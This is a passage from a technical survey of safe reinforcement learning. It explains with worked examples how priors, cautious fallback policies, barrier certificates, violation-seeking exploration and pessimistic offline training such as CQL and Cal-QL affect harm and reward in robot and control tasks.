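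Mitta and colleagues suggest that the 1% limit was too low for this prior, and a simple case shows how that could happen. Suppose the learner walks alongside a straight row of unsafe cells with one safe cell in between, so that it has to slip twice to fall in. With five actions, the weakly informative prior gives a slip towards the row a 6.25% chance at each step, so the two-step risk is 0.4%. With nine actions and the same counts, each slip has an estimated chance of 5%, but three of them lead towards the row. The risk is then 15% at each step and about 2.3% for both, so the same walk now exceeds the 1% limit. With the highly informative prior, the two-step risk is 0.08%, which meets even the strictest limit.

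Only the highly informative prior with the 0.33% limit kept failures to one or two per 500 episodes in both versions while the learner crossed more than 80% of the time. That prior was designed to be accurate or nearly accurate, and the game does not test a prior that is confident and wrong. Ten runs on one small grid are too few to show how large these effects would be elsewhere.

The researchers also tried the uninformative prior and the 33% limit on a version of Pac-Man with about ten times as many states. A learner that calculated risk two steps ahead took 311 episodes and 77 failures to reach a 75% success rate. One that looked three steps ahead took 275 episodes and 68 failures, while Q-learning never won in 1,500 episodes. Each figure comes from a single run. Looking further ahead also raises the risk estimates, so a lower limit might have had the same effect.

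### A cautious policy as the prior

The strict, uninformed learner had only a guess to fall back on when no action met its limit. SOOPER, a method that Wendl and colleagues first presented at a workshop in 2025, gives the learner a complete policy that is already safe. An engineer can train this policy in a simulator or on old recordings. The policy usually earns less reward than it could because it must be safe despite the simulator's errors or the gaps in the recordings.

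The learner explores with a second policy. Before each action, it adds up the harm so far in the episode, the harm its model predicts if it takes the action and then switches to the cautious policy, and a penalty for the model's uncertainty along that route. It takes the action only if the total is below the limit.

Suppose the limit is 10, the harm so far is 4 and the predicted harm is 3. If the uncertainty penalty is 4, the total is 11 and the cautious policy takes over. Once more data has reduced the penalty to 1, the total is 8 and the learner may take the same action. The learner only has to verify that the cautious policy could still finish the episode safely from the next state, whereas OptPess-LP has to certify an entire policy before an episode begins.

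Between episodes, the learner improves its exploring policy by simulating runs in its own model. A run ends if the cautious policy would take over, and the learner receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from there. This steers the learner towards routes that avoid a takeover, if safe routes with higher rewards exist. The learner also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, and the data from those visits reduce the uncertainty penalty. In simulated tests, takeovers became rarer as training went on.

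*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method from the same research group, separates these aims. Its learner gathers information for a fixed number of episodes without regard to reward, then pursues the task. The final policy is provably close to the best one, but rewards during learning can be arbitrarily poor. Because SOOPER pursues reward and information together, Wendl and colleagues could prove a bound on regret for the whole of learning.

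### What the regret theorem assumes

With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of N episodes respects the limit on expected harm, and regret is at most of order

Γ^(7/2) · √N,

where Γ is the most information that roughly N log N observations could give about how the system behaves. The average regret per episode is sure to shrink towards zero only if Γ grows slowly. If Γ grew in proportion to a power of N, that power would have to be below 1/7.

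The constant left out of this bound depends on the cautious policy. The safety gap is the part of the harm limit that would remain unused if the learner followed the best safe policy and switched to the cautious one at the worst possible moment. When the gap is small, the bound grows with its inverse square, so halving the gap can quadruple the bound. A cautious policy that does little harm leaves a wider gap, just as a low-harm baseline left a wider margin in the warehouse.

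The theorem also assumes that the cautious policy does no more expected harm than the best safe policy, whatever state it starts from. If this is false but the cautious policy still meets the limit, learning remains safe. However, the learner may reach only the best policy from which it can always hand over safely, even if a better safe policy exists.

The theorem requires a known bound on the norm of the system's dynamics, which engineers can rarely supply. The practical version of SOOPER instead estimates its uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks. The experiments are therefore evidence about the method, but the theorem does not guarantee their results.

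### The race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, despite delays in its controls and in the motion-capture system that tracked it. Harm from a collision was proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so hitting a tyre at twice the speed counted four times as much. Leaving the permitted area also counted as harm.

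The cautious policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. Over five repetitions, the learner ended with roughly twice that policy's reward, and the measured harm stayed within the limit throughout training.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained the cautious policy on 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of real driving, with a penalty for entering situations that the data did not cover well. The learner again improved on its starting policy while staying within the limit. The policy from the simulator had done the driving, so the data were not a fully independent source of prior knowledge. Still, the experiment shows that a small amount of real data can provide enough prior knowledge, at least when a reasonably safe policy collects it.

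These experiments did not include a learner without a prior, and they did not vary how good the prior was. They show that a cautious policy can make safe learning practical on a fast machine, but they do not show how many trials a better policy would save.

Vignola and colleagues used the car to test the value of pessimism. Their learner draws several models that fit its prior and its data, and tries only policies that are safe in all of them. Over three repetitions, it improved on its starting policy and stayed safe. A version that relied on the models' average prediction did more harm during training, although it started from the same recorded data.

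They criticize methods such as SOOPER for being too cautious and for needing carefully tuned exploration bonuses. Some of SOOPER's own simulated tests support this. In a task where a cart had to swing a pole upright, smaller uncertainty penalties led to higher rewards, though larger ones kept the harm within the limit more reliably. The exploration bonus also needed tuning, because the safe set stayed too narrow if the bonus was too small, and trials were wasted on exploration if it was too large.

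In the theory behind the newer method, a weak prior also requires more computation. The number of models sufficient for the safety guarantee grows exponentially with the square of the assumed norm bound. For a system with one state variable, raising the bound from 1 to 3 multiplies that number by about 55. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer models were enough in practice.

### Simulated tests with worse priors

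Wendl and colleagues varied the prior in simulation. In one task, a robot had to reach a series of targets while avoiding hazard zones and loose objects. They trained three cautious policies, each allowing for a different gap between the simulator and the real task. The policies earned different rewards at first, but learners that started from any of them reached the best performance without breaking the harm limit. All three policies were safe to begin with, so the experiment tested overly cautious priors but not false ones.

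Another test came closer to a false prior. The researchers trained cautious policies without disturbances, then added random errors to the learner's commands, as large as 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. In all five simulated tasks, the learner stayed within the limit and lost no performance. The starting policies were cautious enough to cover errors absent from their training, but larger errors or less cautious policies could have pushed the learner past the limit.

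A prior can keep the learner safe, and it can also show it how to do the task. A third test helps to separate these two benefits. The researchers halved the radius of the robot's target, which made it harder to find, and compared four learners over 200 episodes.

| Exploring policy starts from | What takes over near the limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A policy trained on the larger target | The same policy | Learned fastest, within the limit |
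| A policy trained on the larger target | A hand-written braking rule | Learned more slowly, within the limit |
| Nothing | The policy trained on the larger target | Did not learn the task in time |
| Nothing | The braking rule | Did not learn the task in time |

The braking rule kept the robot safe but did not bring it closer to the target. The second learner also used a different test for when to intervene, so the braking rule may not account for the whole difference in speed.

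The first and third learners had the same good safe policy to fall back on, but only the first began with a rough idea of how to reach the target. The third failed to learn the task in 200 episodes. Much of the prior's value here therefore came from ordinary knowledge of the task, which would also help a learner with no safety limit. The researchers did not test a learner that had neither a safety limit nor prior knowledge, so we can't tell how much of the third learner's delay came from caution and how much from the difficulty of finding a small target.

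## Simulated robots: reward, violations and the shortage of bad examples

Many researchers test safe learning on simulated robots that have to reach targets without touching hazards. The AI company OpenAI released an influential early set of these tests, Safety Gym, in 2019. A robot moves through a cluttered area to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. The robot can be Point, which only turns and moves back and forth; Car, which has two driven wheels; or Doggo, which walks on four legs. The hazards include forbidden zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so the learner can't memorize a route.

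*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, compared five algorithms on 18 simulated robot tasks. The robot can sense the objects around it but learns that they are harmful only by touching them. Each step with an unsafe contact counts as one unit of harm. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the limit was an average of 25 units per episode.

Two of the five algorithms, PPO and TRPO, ignore harm. Two more are versions of PPO and TRPO with an adjustable penalty for harm. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced the tests, illustrates the penalty with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and is fined for collisions. The developers choose an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets that rate. The fifth algorithm, CPO, calculates a new penalty at every update. The table gives averages over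 the 18 tasks, scaled so that PPO scores 1.

| Algorithm | Final reward | Final harm above the limit | Harm per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO with a fine | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a fine | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The fines cut harm during training by about three quarters, but they cut reward by roughly as much. The loss of reward was larger where hazards were dense. In the easier half of the tasks, the two learners with fines earned 35% and 51% of PPO's reward, and in the harder half they earned 13% and 15%. With Doggo they earned 0% and 5%, although PPO and TRPO learned to walk. Not all of the lost reward is due to caution, because PPO earned some of its reward by running through hazards, which no safe policy may do.

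The last column counts all the harm done during training, but it may not show how serious the violations were. A robot that brushes past 100 hazards has the same total as one that sits inside a single hazard for 100 steps. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) therefore proposes a measure based on the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps.

Ray and colleagues also pointed out that learners such as PPO, which discard old experience, have to keep having accidents to learn from them. Learners that store their accidents should need fewer, but they can also run short of examples.

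### Why a safe learner runs short of violations

In *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) studied this shortage on 14 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. Their learner uses past violations to estimate which states lead to new ones. As it becomes safer, violations make up a smaller share of its data and its estimates get worse, so it starts making unsafe moves again. Yang and colleagues call this the safety paradox.

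The method scores each state by the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. In the experiments γ is 0.97, so a state exactly 10 steps from a violation scores 0.74 and a state 100 steps away scores 0.05. A state that can never lead to a violation scores 0. Since a neural network rarely outputs exactly 0, the learner treats an action as safe if its score is at most 0.1.

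Suppose the learner estimates a state's score by running its policy K times from that state and averaging γᴺ. Let μ be the mean of N and σ its standard deviation. Yang and colleagues' first theorem states that the expected relative error is at most

|ln γ| · σ/√K + (ln γ)² · σ²/γ^μ.

A safer policy takes longer to reach a violation, so μ rises. Their second theorem gives conditions under which σ rises too, or at least does not fall:

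- The state has a measurable distance from the nearest violation, and this distance changes by at most a fixed amount per step.
- Far from any violation, the time the robot takes to cover the first stretch of that distance is only weakly related to the time it takes to cover the rest.
- Each step of the safer policy is less likely to bring the robot closer to a violation, but under both policies the chance is still at least 50%.
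- Both policies are certain to cause a violation eventually.

### A robot drifting towards a hazard

Yang and colleagues illustrate the theorems with a random walk. A robot starts L steps from a hazard. At each move it steps towards the hazard with probability p, which is above 50%, and otherwise steps back. On average it reaches the hazard after L/(2p − 1) moves, and the variance is 4p(1 − p)L/(2p − 1)³. (The paper prints L² in the variance, but the walk consists of L independent stages, whose variances add up.)

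For L = 10 and γ = 0.97, the exact standard error of the estimated score can be calculated:

| Chance of stepping towards the hazard | Average moves to reach it | Standard deviation | Relative error after 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12.5 | 2.7 | 0.8% |
| 60% | 50 | 35 | 6% |
| 55% | 100 | 99 | 10% |

The safest of these robots has about 13 times the error of the most reckless one and needs 10,000 moves to complete its 100 runs, compared with 1,250. The paradox therefore appears in this example, but the theorem's bound is far too loose to predict its size. The bound is about 2%, 520% and more than 19,000% for the three rows.

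Relative error may also exaggerate the problem. The learner compares the score itself with a threshold of 0.1, and the absolute error is about 0.019 in both of the last two rows.

A more serious limitation is that the theorems cover only policies that move towards the hazard at least half the time. If p is below 50%, the robot may never reach the hazard, so the average number of moves is infinite and the first theorem no longer applies. Competent policies usually have p below 50%, so evidence that nearly safe learners suffer from the paradox has to come from experiments.

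### A second policy that seeks violations

Yang and colleagues' remedy, feasible dual policy iteration, trains a second policy to cause violations. When more than 95% of recent states look safe, this policy starts collecting half of the data. The total amount of data stays the same.

The second policy takes actions that the main one would rarely choose, so the learner has to give the second policy's data less weight. If the main policy would take an action 10% of the time and the second takes it 50%, the weight is 0.2. The weights multiply along a route, so after three such actions the weight is 0.008. To keep the data useful, training limits how far the two policies can differ. When the researchers doubled that limit, average harm over eight tasks rose twentyfold.

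The next table shows results for the Point robot near the end of training, averaged over five runs. It again includes PPO with its adjustable fine. SAC is a learning algorithm that stores and reuses its experience, and the last three methods are built on SAC or a closely related algorithm.

| Method | Unsafe steps per episode, reaching goals | Reward, reaching goals | Unsafe steps per episode, pushing a box | Reward, pushing a box |
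|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with an adjustable fine | 5.55 | 3.8 | 5.17 | 1.9 |
| SAC with an adjustable fine | 0.09 | 14.7 | 2.27 | 14.5 |
| Fixed penalty | 0.58 | 24.7 | 0.38 | 21.1 |
| Yang and colleagues, one policy | 0.61 | 26.5 | 0.78 | 19.1 |
| Yang and colleagues, two policies | 0.09 | 25.8 | 0.44 | 22.7 |

In the goal task, adding the second policy cut unsafe steps by 85% and reward by 3%. In the box task, the difference in unsafe steps was smaller than the variation between runs.

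Other measurements support the explanation. Violations made up less than 1% of the stored data in nearly every task without the second policy, and the share was about ten times as high with it in most tasks. In the four tasks where the researchers compared predicted scores with actual outcomes, the errors were much smaller when the learner had both policies.

These results suggest that the algorithms caused much of the lost reward in 2019. In the goal task, the learner with two policies earned 7% more reward than PPO, which had no safety limit, and did 0.2% as much harm. Over eight tasks, it averaged 94% of PPO's reward and 0.3% of its harm. The eight tasks differ from the 18 used in 2019 and include none of the harder layouts, but they show that a robot can avoid hazards without giving up most of its reward.

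Those figures describe the main policy at the end of training and leave out the harm that the second policy caused by design. Training takes two million steps, so each percentage point of violations in the data represents 20,000 unsafe steps. These steps do no real harm in a simulator, which is where Yang and colleagues intended the method to be used. On a real robot, the second policy would cause the harm that the safety limit is meant to prevent. The main policy could still help a real robot if the simulator is accurate enough, for example as the cautious policy that SOOPER falls back on.

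### Learning without any violations

Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, used four simulated balancing tasks to test whether a learner can find out where the hazards are without running into them. Their learner, CRABS, starts with a policy that is safe but earns almost no reward. It has no recorded data and no model of how the machine responds to its actions, but the user specifies which states are unsafe. In one task, a pole must not tilt more than 1.5 radians (86°) from vertical.

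This information leaves out states that are within the limit but already beyond rescue, such as a pole at 80° that is falling fast. To avoid them, CRABS trains a neural network called a barrier certificate, which assigns a number to every state. The certificate has to meet three conditions:

1. The starting state has a number of at least zero.
2. Every unsafe state has a negative number.
3. From any state with a number of at least zero, the policy leads only to other states with numbers of at least zero.

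A policy that meets all three conditions can never reach an unsafe state. Checking the third condition means predicting what the machine will do next, so CRABS trains several models on its own data and requires the condition to hold for all their predictions. At first the predictions differ for most states, so CRABS can certify only a small region around its starting policy. The region grows as new data bring the predictions closer together.

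CRABS explores by trying random variations on its current policy. It takes a varied action only if every model predicts that the machine will stay in the certified region, and otherwise follows the current policy.

CRABS had no violations in four runs of each task. Earlier methods had at least 80 unsafe episodes even on a simple pendulum, and often hundreds. Two of these methods also started with 40,000 recorded steps, and the comparison did not count the unsafe ones.

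This safety reduced the final reward in some tasks. SAC without a safety constraint ended with the highest reward in two of the four, both of which reward working close to the limit. CRABS learned faster at the start of training in every task, and Luo and Ma suspect its strict safety was the reason. As in the bridge game, a violation ended the episode.

The shortage of violations is not a problem for CRABS, because it is given the unsafe states in advance and every safe step improves its models of how the machine moves. Yang and colleagues' learner, by contrast, has to learn from violations what counts as unsafe.

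The method has so far succeeded only on small systems, whose states consist of two to four numbers. Luo and Ma found that larger systems need far more data before the models are accurate enough, and they left that problem open. They offer no formal guarantee, because a neural network's estimate of its own uncertainty may be wrong. The certificate is also hard to get right. When they replaced the learned certificate with a handwritten one, the learner had many violations and earned little reward. They suspect that it sometimes reached states where it could find no action that stayed inside the region defined by the handwritten certificate.

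### Learning from a limited number of accidents

If nobody knows in advance which states are unsafe, the learner has to take some damage to find out. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) proved that the learner can identify every unsafe action after a finite expected number of dangerous trials.

The analysis begins with a row of machines, some of which occasionally cause damage. The learner picks machines at random and discards each one the first time it causes damage. If a machine causes damage with probability q, the learner uses it 1/q times on average before discarding it. With three dangerous machines, whose probabilities are 50%, 10% and 1%, the learner therefore makes 2 + 10 + 100 = 112 dangerous trials on average, but has only three accidents, one per machine. It never discards a safe machine.

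In an ordinary bandit problem, regret grows for as long as the learner runs, because no finite number of trials proves which of two machines pays more on average. Here a single accident proves that a machine is dangerous, so the expected number of dangerous trials stops growing.

However, the learner can't determine when it has found all the dangerous machines unless it is given a minimum rate at which they cause damage, because a hazard may be too rare to have appeared yet. Suppose it has ten machines, three of them dangerous, and each dangerous one causes damage at least 1% of the time. The paper's bounds then imply that the learner finds all three within about 1,270 trials on average, and within about 7,100 with 99% confidence.

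Tolerating some damage makes the problem harder, because one accident no longer proves that a machine is too dangerous. Suppose a machine is allowed to cause damage in up to 10% of its uses. The learner wants to discard every machine above that rate while wrongly discarding at most 5% of machines with rates of 5% or less. The bound allows an average of 146 uses of each dangerous machine. If the learner also wants to keep machines with rates of up to 8%, the number rises to about 1,180.

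Castellano and colleagues extended the result to tasks with many steps, where damage may appear some time after the action that made it unavoidable. The learner works backwards from observed damage to find such actions, much as SUCBVI does from unsafe states. With S states and A actions, the expected number of trials needed to find all unsafe actions is at most

(L + 1) · (SA/ρ) · ln(SA + 1),

where L is the longest delay before damage can appear and ρ is a lower bound on the probability of any outcome that can occur. For a warehouse with 10 locations, 4 moves, a delay of up to 3 steps and a ρ of 10%, this comes to about 5,900. The same number limits the expected dangerous trials, since at worst every trial is dangerous. Unlike the bounds for learning a good policy, this one contains no 1/ε², because the learner only has to discover that damage is possible and does not have to measure how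 likely it is.

The theorem assumes that the learner can try any action in any state at any time, which usually requires a simulator. It also counts an action as unsafe if there is any chance that it will lead to damage the learner's later actions can't prevent. In the bridge game, where the learner can slip on every move, hardly any action would count as safe.

Castellano and colleagues' simulated robot first learned which moves led to collisions in a room with an obstacle. An ordinary Q-learner then used this knowledge to learn a route to a goal. It reached the goal safely in all 100 test runs at every stage of training the researchers checked. A Q-learner without the knowledge succeeded in 49 of 100 runs after 20,000 episodes, and did no better after 50,000.

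The robot clearly learned the route more easily once it knew the hazards. But finding them had taken two million episodes, any of which could end in a collision. That is 40 times as many episodes as the uninformed Q-learner had used by the last check. Learning the hazards first would make more sense for a robot with many tasks in the same room, because the unsafe moves stay the same when the goal changes.

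## Training on recorded data first, then learning by trial

Castellano and colleagues' robot could go through two million dangerous episodes because it never left the simulator. Many real systems have no simulator good enough for that, but they have years of operating records. *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (Wang, White and White, 2025) gives the example of a hospital's heating and cooling system. The present controller keeps patients comfortable but probably wastes energy. A learner can train on the controller's records at no risk, but then it has to improve by trial while patients are in the building. Researchers call this second stage *fine-tuning*.

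The records give the learner a strong prior about the settings the controller used often and a weak one about everything else.

### Why untried actions look too good

Most offline learners estimate the *value* of each action in each state, which is the total reward expected from taking that action and then following the learner's policy. To update a value, the learner adds the recorded reward to the estimated value of the action its policy would take next. If that next action never appears in the records, a neural network has to extrapolate its value.

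Some of the network's value estimates for unrecorded actions are too high. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains that the learner trains its policy to choose actions with high estimated values, so the policy drifts towards the actions that the network has overestimated. Suppose an unrecorded action is worth 2 and the network guesses 10. The learner then prefers it to any action it values at less than 10, and overestimates by about 8 every action that leads to this state. A learner making real trials would take the action, receive 2 and correct the estimate, but an offline learner can't do this because it has only the recorded data.

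Luck can have the same effect on actions that the records contain only a few times. Suppose the hospital's usual setting succeeds on 60% of days. The controller has also tried 20 unusual settings for four days each, and each has a true success rate of 50%. There is a 72% chance that at least one of the 20 succeeded on all four days. A learner that trusts averages would then switch the hospital to such a setting, lowering its success rate from 60% to 50%. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this problem spurious correlation.

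### Marking down what the records rarely show

Jin and colleagues' remedy is to take the bonus that an optimistic learner adds to uncertain actions and subtract it as a penalty instead:

penalized value = estimated reward + estimated value of the next state − penalty.

The penalty has to be at least as large as the error in the estimate, with high probability. For a single decision, the argument that this works is short. Call the learner's choice *c* and the truly best action *b*. Then

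true value of *c* ≥ penalized value of *c* ≥ penalized value of *b* ≥ true value of *b* − 2 × penalty of *b*.

The first step holds because a penalized value never exceeds the true one, and the second because the learner chose *c*. The third holds because the estimate for *b* may be too low by one penalty before the learner subtracts another. The learner therefore loses at most twice the penalty of the best action, however badly the records cover the others. The penalties along the best policy's route add up over many steps. Jin and colleagues also proved that, for one broad class of problems, no offline method can do much better in the worst case.

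Suppose the hospital's records contain 2,500 days of the usual setting, A, which succeeded on 60% of them, and 25 days of a better setting, B, which succeeded on 70%. The learner subtracts a penalty of 1/√n from each setting's success rate, where n is the number of days of data for that setting. This penalty is about twice the uncertainty in the success rate. A's penalized value is 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58, and B's is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50, so the learner keeps A. The next table shows how many more days of B the learner would need before B's penalized value exceeded A's, if B kept succeeding 70% of the time.

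| Days of B in the records | B's penalized value | Further days of B needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.30 | 69 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 45 |
| 64 | 0.575 | 6 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0 |

A learner that always takes the action with the highest penalized value never makes those further trials. It keeps using A, so B's estimate doesn't change, while A's penalty shrinks a little each day. This is like the hot stove effect, except that the learner avoids B without having had a bad result from it. An optimistic learner with the same records would compare 0.62 for A with 0.90 for B and try B on the first day.

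The penalty formula partly determines how many actions a pessimistic learner avoids. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes penalties based on the largest possible spread of outcomes as overly pessimistic, and those based on the spread estimated from the data as preferable. If the hospital scored each day on a continuous scale and the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.1, B's penalty after 25 days would be about 0.04. The learner would then choose B without any further trials.

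### The Conservative Q-Learning objective

Counting past trials works when there are few states. For problems that need a neural network, Kumar and colleagues proposed Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which builds the pessimism into training. Let Q(s, a) be the network's value for action a in state s. The network learns by minimizing

α · (E[Q(s, b)] − E[Q(s, a)]) + ½ · E[(Q(s, a) − (r + γQ(s′, b′)))²].

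Here s is a recorded state, a is the action recorded there, and b is the action that the learner's policy would take. The recorded reward is r, the next state is s′, and b′ is the policy's action in s′. E is an average over the records, and γ discounts later rewards.

- E[Q(s, b)] is the average value of the actions the policy wants to take. Minimizing it pushes those values down.
- −E[Q(s, a)] pushes up the values of the actions in the records, so that they do not sink along with the rest.
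- The squared term is the ordinary training error, which keeps each value close to the recorded reward plus the value of what follows.
- α sets the strength of the pessimism.

For a single decision, the objective lowers an action's value by α(p/q − 1), where p is the probability that the policy takes the action and q is the action's share of the records. Setting B makes up about 1% of the hospital's records. If the policy chooses A and B equally often and α is 0.01, B's value falls by 0.49, from 0.70 to 0.21, while A's rises by 0.005. If B made up 10% of the records, its value would fall by only 0.04 and would stay above A's.

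With α fixed, the deduction depends on how rare an action is in the records, not on how many times the controller tried it. Records ten times as long with the same mix of actions would give the same deduction. Kumar and colleagues proved that a large enough α keeps the learner from overestimating its policy's average value, and that the α needed falls as data accumulate. An engineer with longer records can therefore use a smaller α, but has to choose it. In experiments, CQL often earned two to five times the final return of earlier offline methods.

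### Estimation errors and hazards

This pessimism guards against errors in the estimates, but it protects against a hazard only if the data or the reward records the harm. Suppose the hospital's reward measures energy saved and nobody logged the temperature in the wards. If the old controller often used a setting that overheats one ward, the learner has plenty of data on it, so it applies almost no penalty and adopts the setting. The drone in Berkenkamp and colleagues' second experiment crashed for a similar reason, because its score did not measure the amplified noise. SOOPER, which can also take its cautious policy from recordings, avoids this problem by measuring harm separately from reward.

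The penalty also applies equally to all unfamiliar actions. A rare setting loses the same value whether it is harmless or dangerous, so the learner gives up good options without evidence that it has avoided any harm.

### Values that the learner must first correct

A learner pretrained with pessimism often gets worse before it improves when it starts learning by trial. Hiding good actions can't be pessimism's only effect, because that would just slow improvement from a decent starting policy. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) gave the first clear account of why CQL shows this early decline.

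CQL can push its value estimates far below the return of any real policy. Suppose the pretrained policy's action is worth 0.6, but CQL estimates it at 0.1. When trials begin, the learner tries an action worth only 0.3. The new data raise that action's estimate towards 0.3, and once it passes 0.1, the learner switches to the worse action. It recovers only when its estimates are back on the right scale. In a simulated task where a robot arm picked up an object, Nakamoto and colleagues found that CQL's success rate fell when fine-tuning began and recovered as its values rose to their true range.

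Their method, Cal-QL, changes one line of the objective, replacing Q(s, b) in the first term with the larger of Q(s, b) and the value of a reference policy, usually the policy that collected the data. The learner can estimate the reference value from the recorded returns. Once Q(s, b) falls below that value, the penalty stops lowering it. In the example, a reference value of 0.55 would have kept the estimate for the pretrained action well above the 0.3 that misled the learner.

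The table gives averages over 11 simulated tasks, in which a four-legged robot crossed mazes, an arm worked in a kitchen, a robotic hand handled objects, and an arm picked up and placed a ball. Scores run from 0 to 100. Regret covers only the fine-tuning period and runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is worst.

| Method | Score before trials | Score after trials | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |
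| CQL, penalty kept | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| CQL, then SAC without the penalty | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
| SAC with the recorded data but no pretraining | – | 23 | 0.86 |
| SAC from nothing | – | 4 | 0.96 |

Judging by the first two rows, excess pessimism almost doubled the regret. But a learner with badly scaled pessimistic values still did far better than one that started from scratch.

The size of the correction depended on what the recorded data covered. Nakamoto and colleagues collected data for one maze with a scripted controller that always walked from one fixed point to another. CQL trained on this data had values that were much too low, and its performance dropped when trials began and never recovered. With varied data for a maze of the same size, CQL's values needed little correction and it performed about as well as Cal-QL. Narrow data therefore slowed learning both by leaving out untried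 actions and by distorting the values of familiar ones.

Later methods tried to correct the values before trials began. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL*, estimated the offline policy's values again from the records, without pessimism. With that step alone, performance fell sharply and stayed low, because the policy's preferred actions no longer had the highest values. The method worked only after they also capped any value that exceeded that of the policy's preferred action. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead limit the distortion during offline training by updating values from several recorded steps at a time, which keeps the estimates closer to the values of the policy that collected the data.

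### Old records and the penalty, tested separately

Nakamoto and colleagues' learners kept training on the old records while they collected new data. When such a learner stays stable, either the records or the pessimism could be the reason. In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) ran CQL on four simulated tasks, five times each, and changed one thing at a time.

When they kept the penalty but withheld the old records, performance usually fell sharply at the start of fine-tuning. The exception was a door-opening task in which the learner rarely succeeded to begin with. When they withheld the records and also removed the penalty, final performance was at least as good as with the penalty in all four tasks. In these experiments, the old records helped keep performance stable early on, while the penalty limited later improvement.

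ANCHOR is a method for learners that no longer have the old records. It reduces or removes the penalty when trials begin and instead pulls the policy towards the offline policy. The pull weakens steadily and disappears after 40,000 to 160,000 steps, depending on the task. Cho and colleagues compared it with other methods over 400,000 steps on six tasks. WSRL collects some data with the offline policy before it starts learning without a penalty, and PORL keeps only the offline policy and relearns all its values.

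| Method, without old records | Success before trials | Largest drop in the first 100,000 steps | Success after 400,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCHOR | 45.7% | 11.7 points | 95.7% |
| WSRL | 45.0% | 36.7 points | 84.2% |
| PORL | 48.8% | 47.3 points | 79.2% |
| Cal-QL | 44.3% | 34.5 points | 69.2% |
| CQL | 41.3% | 38.5 points | 61.7% |

PORL lost nearly everything it had learned offline, then recovered. Cal-QL also did worse without the recorded data. On one kitchen task it ended at 45%, but it reached 80 out of 100 in Nakamoto and colleagues' experiments, although the two set-ups differed in other ways.

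The comparison somewhat favours ANCHOR because Cho and colleagues picked its best settings for each task, while they mostly ran the other methods with settings from earlier work. Finding the best settings in a hospital would itself take trials. Cho and colleagues also did not test ANCHOR under hard safety limits. A smaller drop in success is a good sign for safety, but a robot can miss its goal without doing harm, or hit something on the way to reaching it.

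Their regret bound shows what a cautious start costs. If the learner stays near the offline policy for T₁ trials, its regret is at most

T₁ × (shortfall of the offline policy) + (loss from small departures) + (regret of ordinary learning afterwards).

If the offline policy falls short of the best one by 0.05 per trial, staying near it for 10,000 trials adds up to a shortfall of 500. If it falls short by 0.5 per trial, the total is 5,000. Caution therefore sacrifices less when the dataset is good. The experiments are consistent with this, since the pull towards the offline policy prevented much larger drops when that policy was already good.

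### Fast learning without the drop

Wang and colleagues studied how much a steady start slows learning. They trained policies offline for three simulated walking and running robots, using data of different quality, and ran each setting 15 times. When they fine-tuned the policies with SAC, learning was fast but performance was terrible at first. On two of the robots, performance fell to a nearly random level whatever the quality of the data, and on the third it fell furthest when fine-tuning started from the best policy. Three conservative methods largely avoided the drop, but they learned much more slowly in several settings.

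Their explanation differs from Nakamoto and colleagues'. Offline pessimism lowers values only in states that the records contain. If exploration takes the learner to a state outside the records, the network's value for that state may be far too high, and the learner then keeps returning there until it has corrected the error. On this account, performance drops because the learner is not pessimistic enough about unfamiliar states, whereas Nakamoto and colleagues attribute the drop to too much pessimism about familiar actions. Both errors can occur in the same learner, and either one makes a poor action look better than the one the policy already prefers.

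Wang and colleagues' method, Automatic Jump Start, limits how much of each episode the exploring policy controls. At first, the offline policy acts for nearly the whole episode and the exploring policy takes over only at the end, when a mistake has little time to do damage. The learner moves the handover earlier only if it estimates from its data that the two policies together would still perform well enough. Averaged over nine settings, this method improved about as much as SAC, and its performance dropped only slightly more than that of the steadiest conservative method.

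How quickly the exploring policy took over depended on the quality of the starting policy. In three sample runs with a near-optimal starting policy, the exploring policy settled at controlling fewer than 100 of the 1,000 steps in each episode. It took over much faster when the starting policy was mediocre. The method still relies on a value estimate from the data, so it is limited by the reward the engineers recorded.

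### Throwing the offline values away

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, went further and learned no values during pretraining. Their learner first imitates the recorded actions. It then trains a new value network on the records, in a warm-up lasting 0.5% of all training steps, before it begins its trials.

They applied this method to four existing algorithms on eight groups of robot-arm tasks, with five runs each. It matched or beat the usual approach in most cases. One algorithm's largest gain was on a puzzle task, where its final success rate rose from below 40% to about 70%. On three more familiar tasks, the method usually made little difference.

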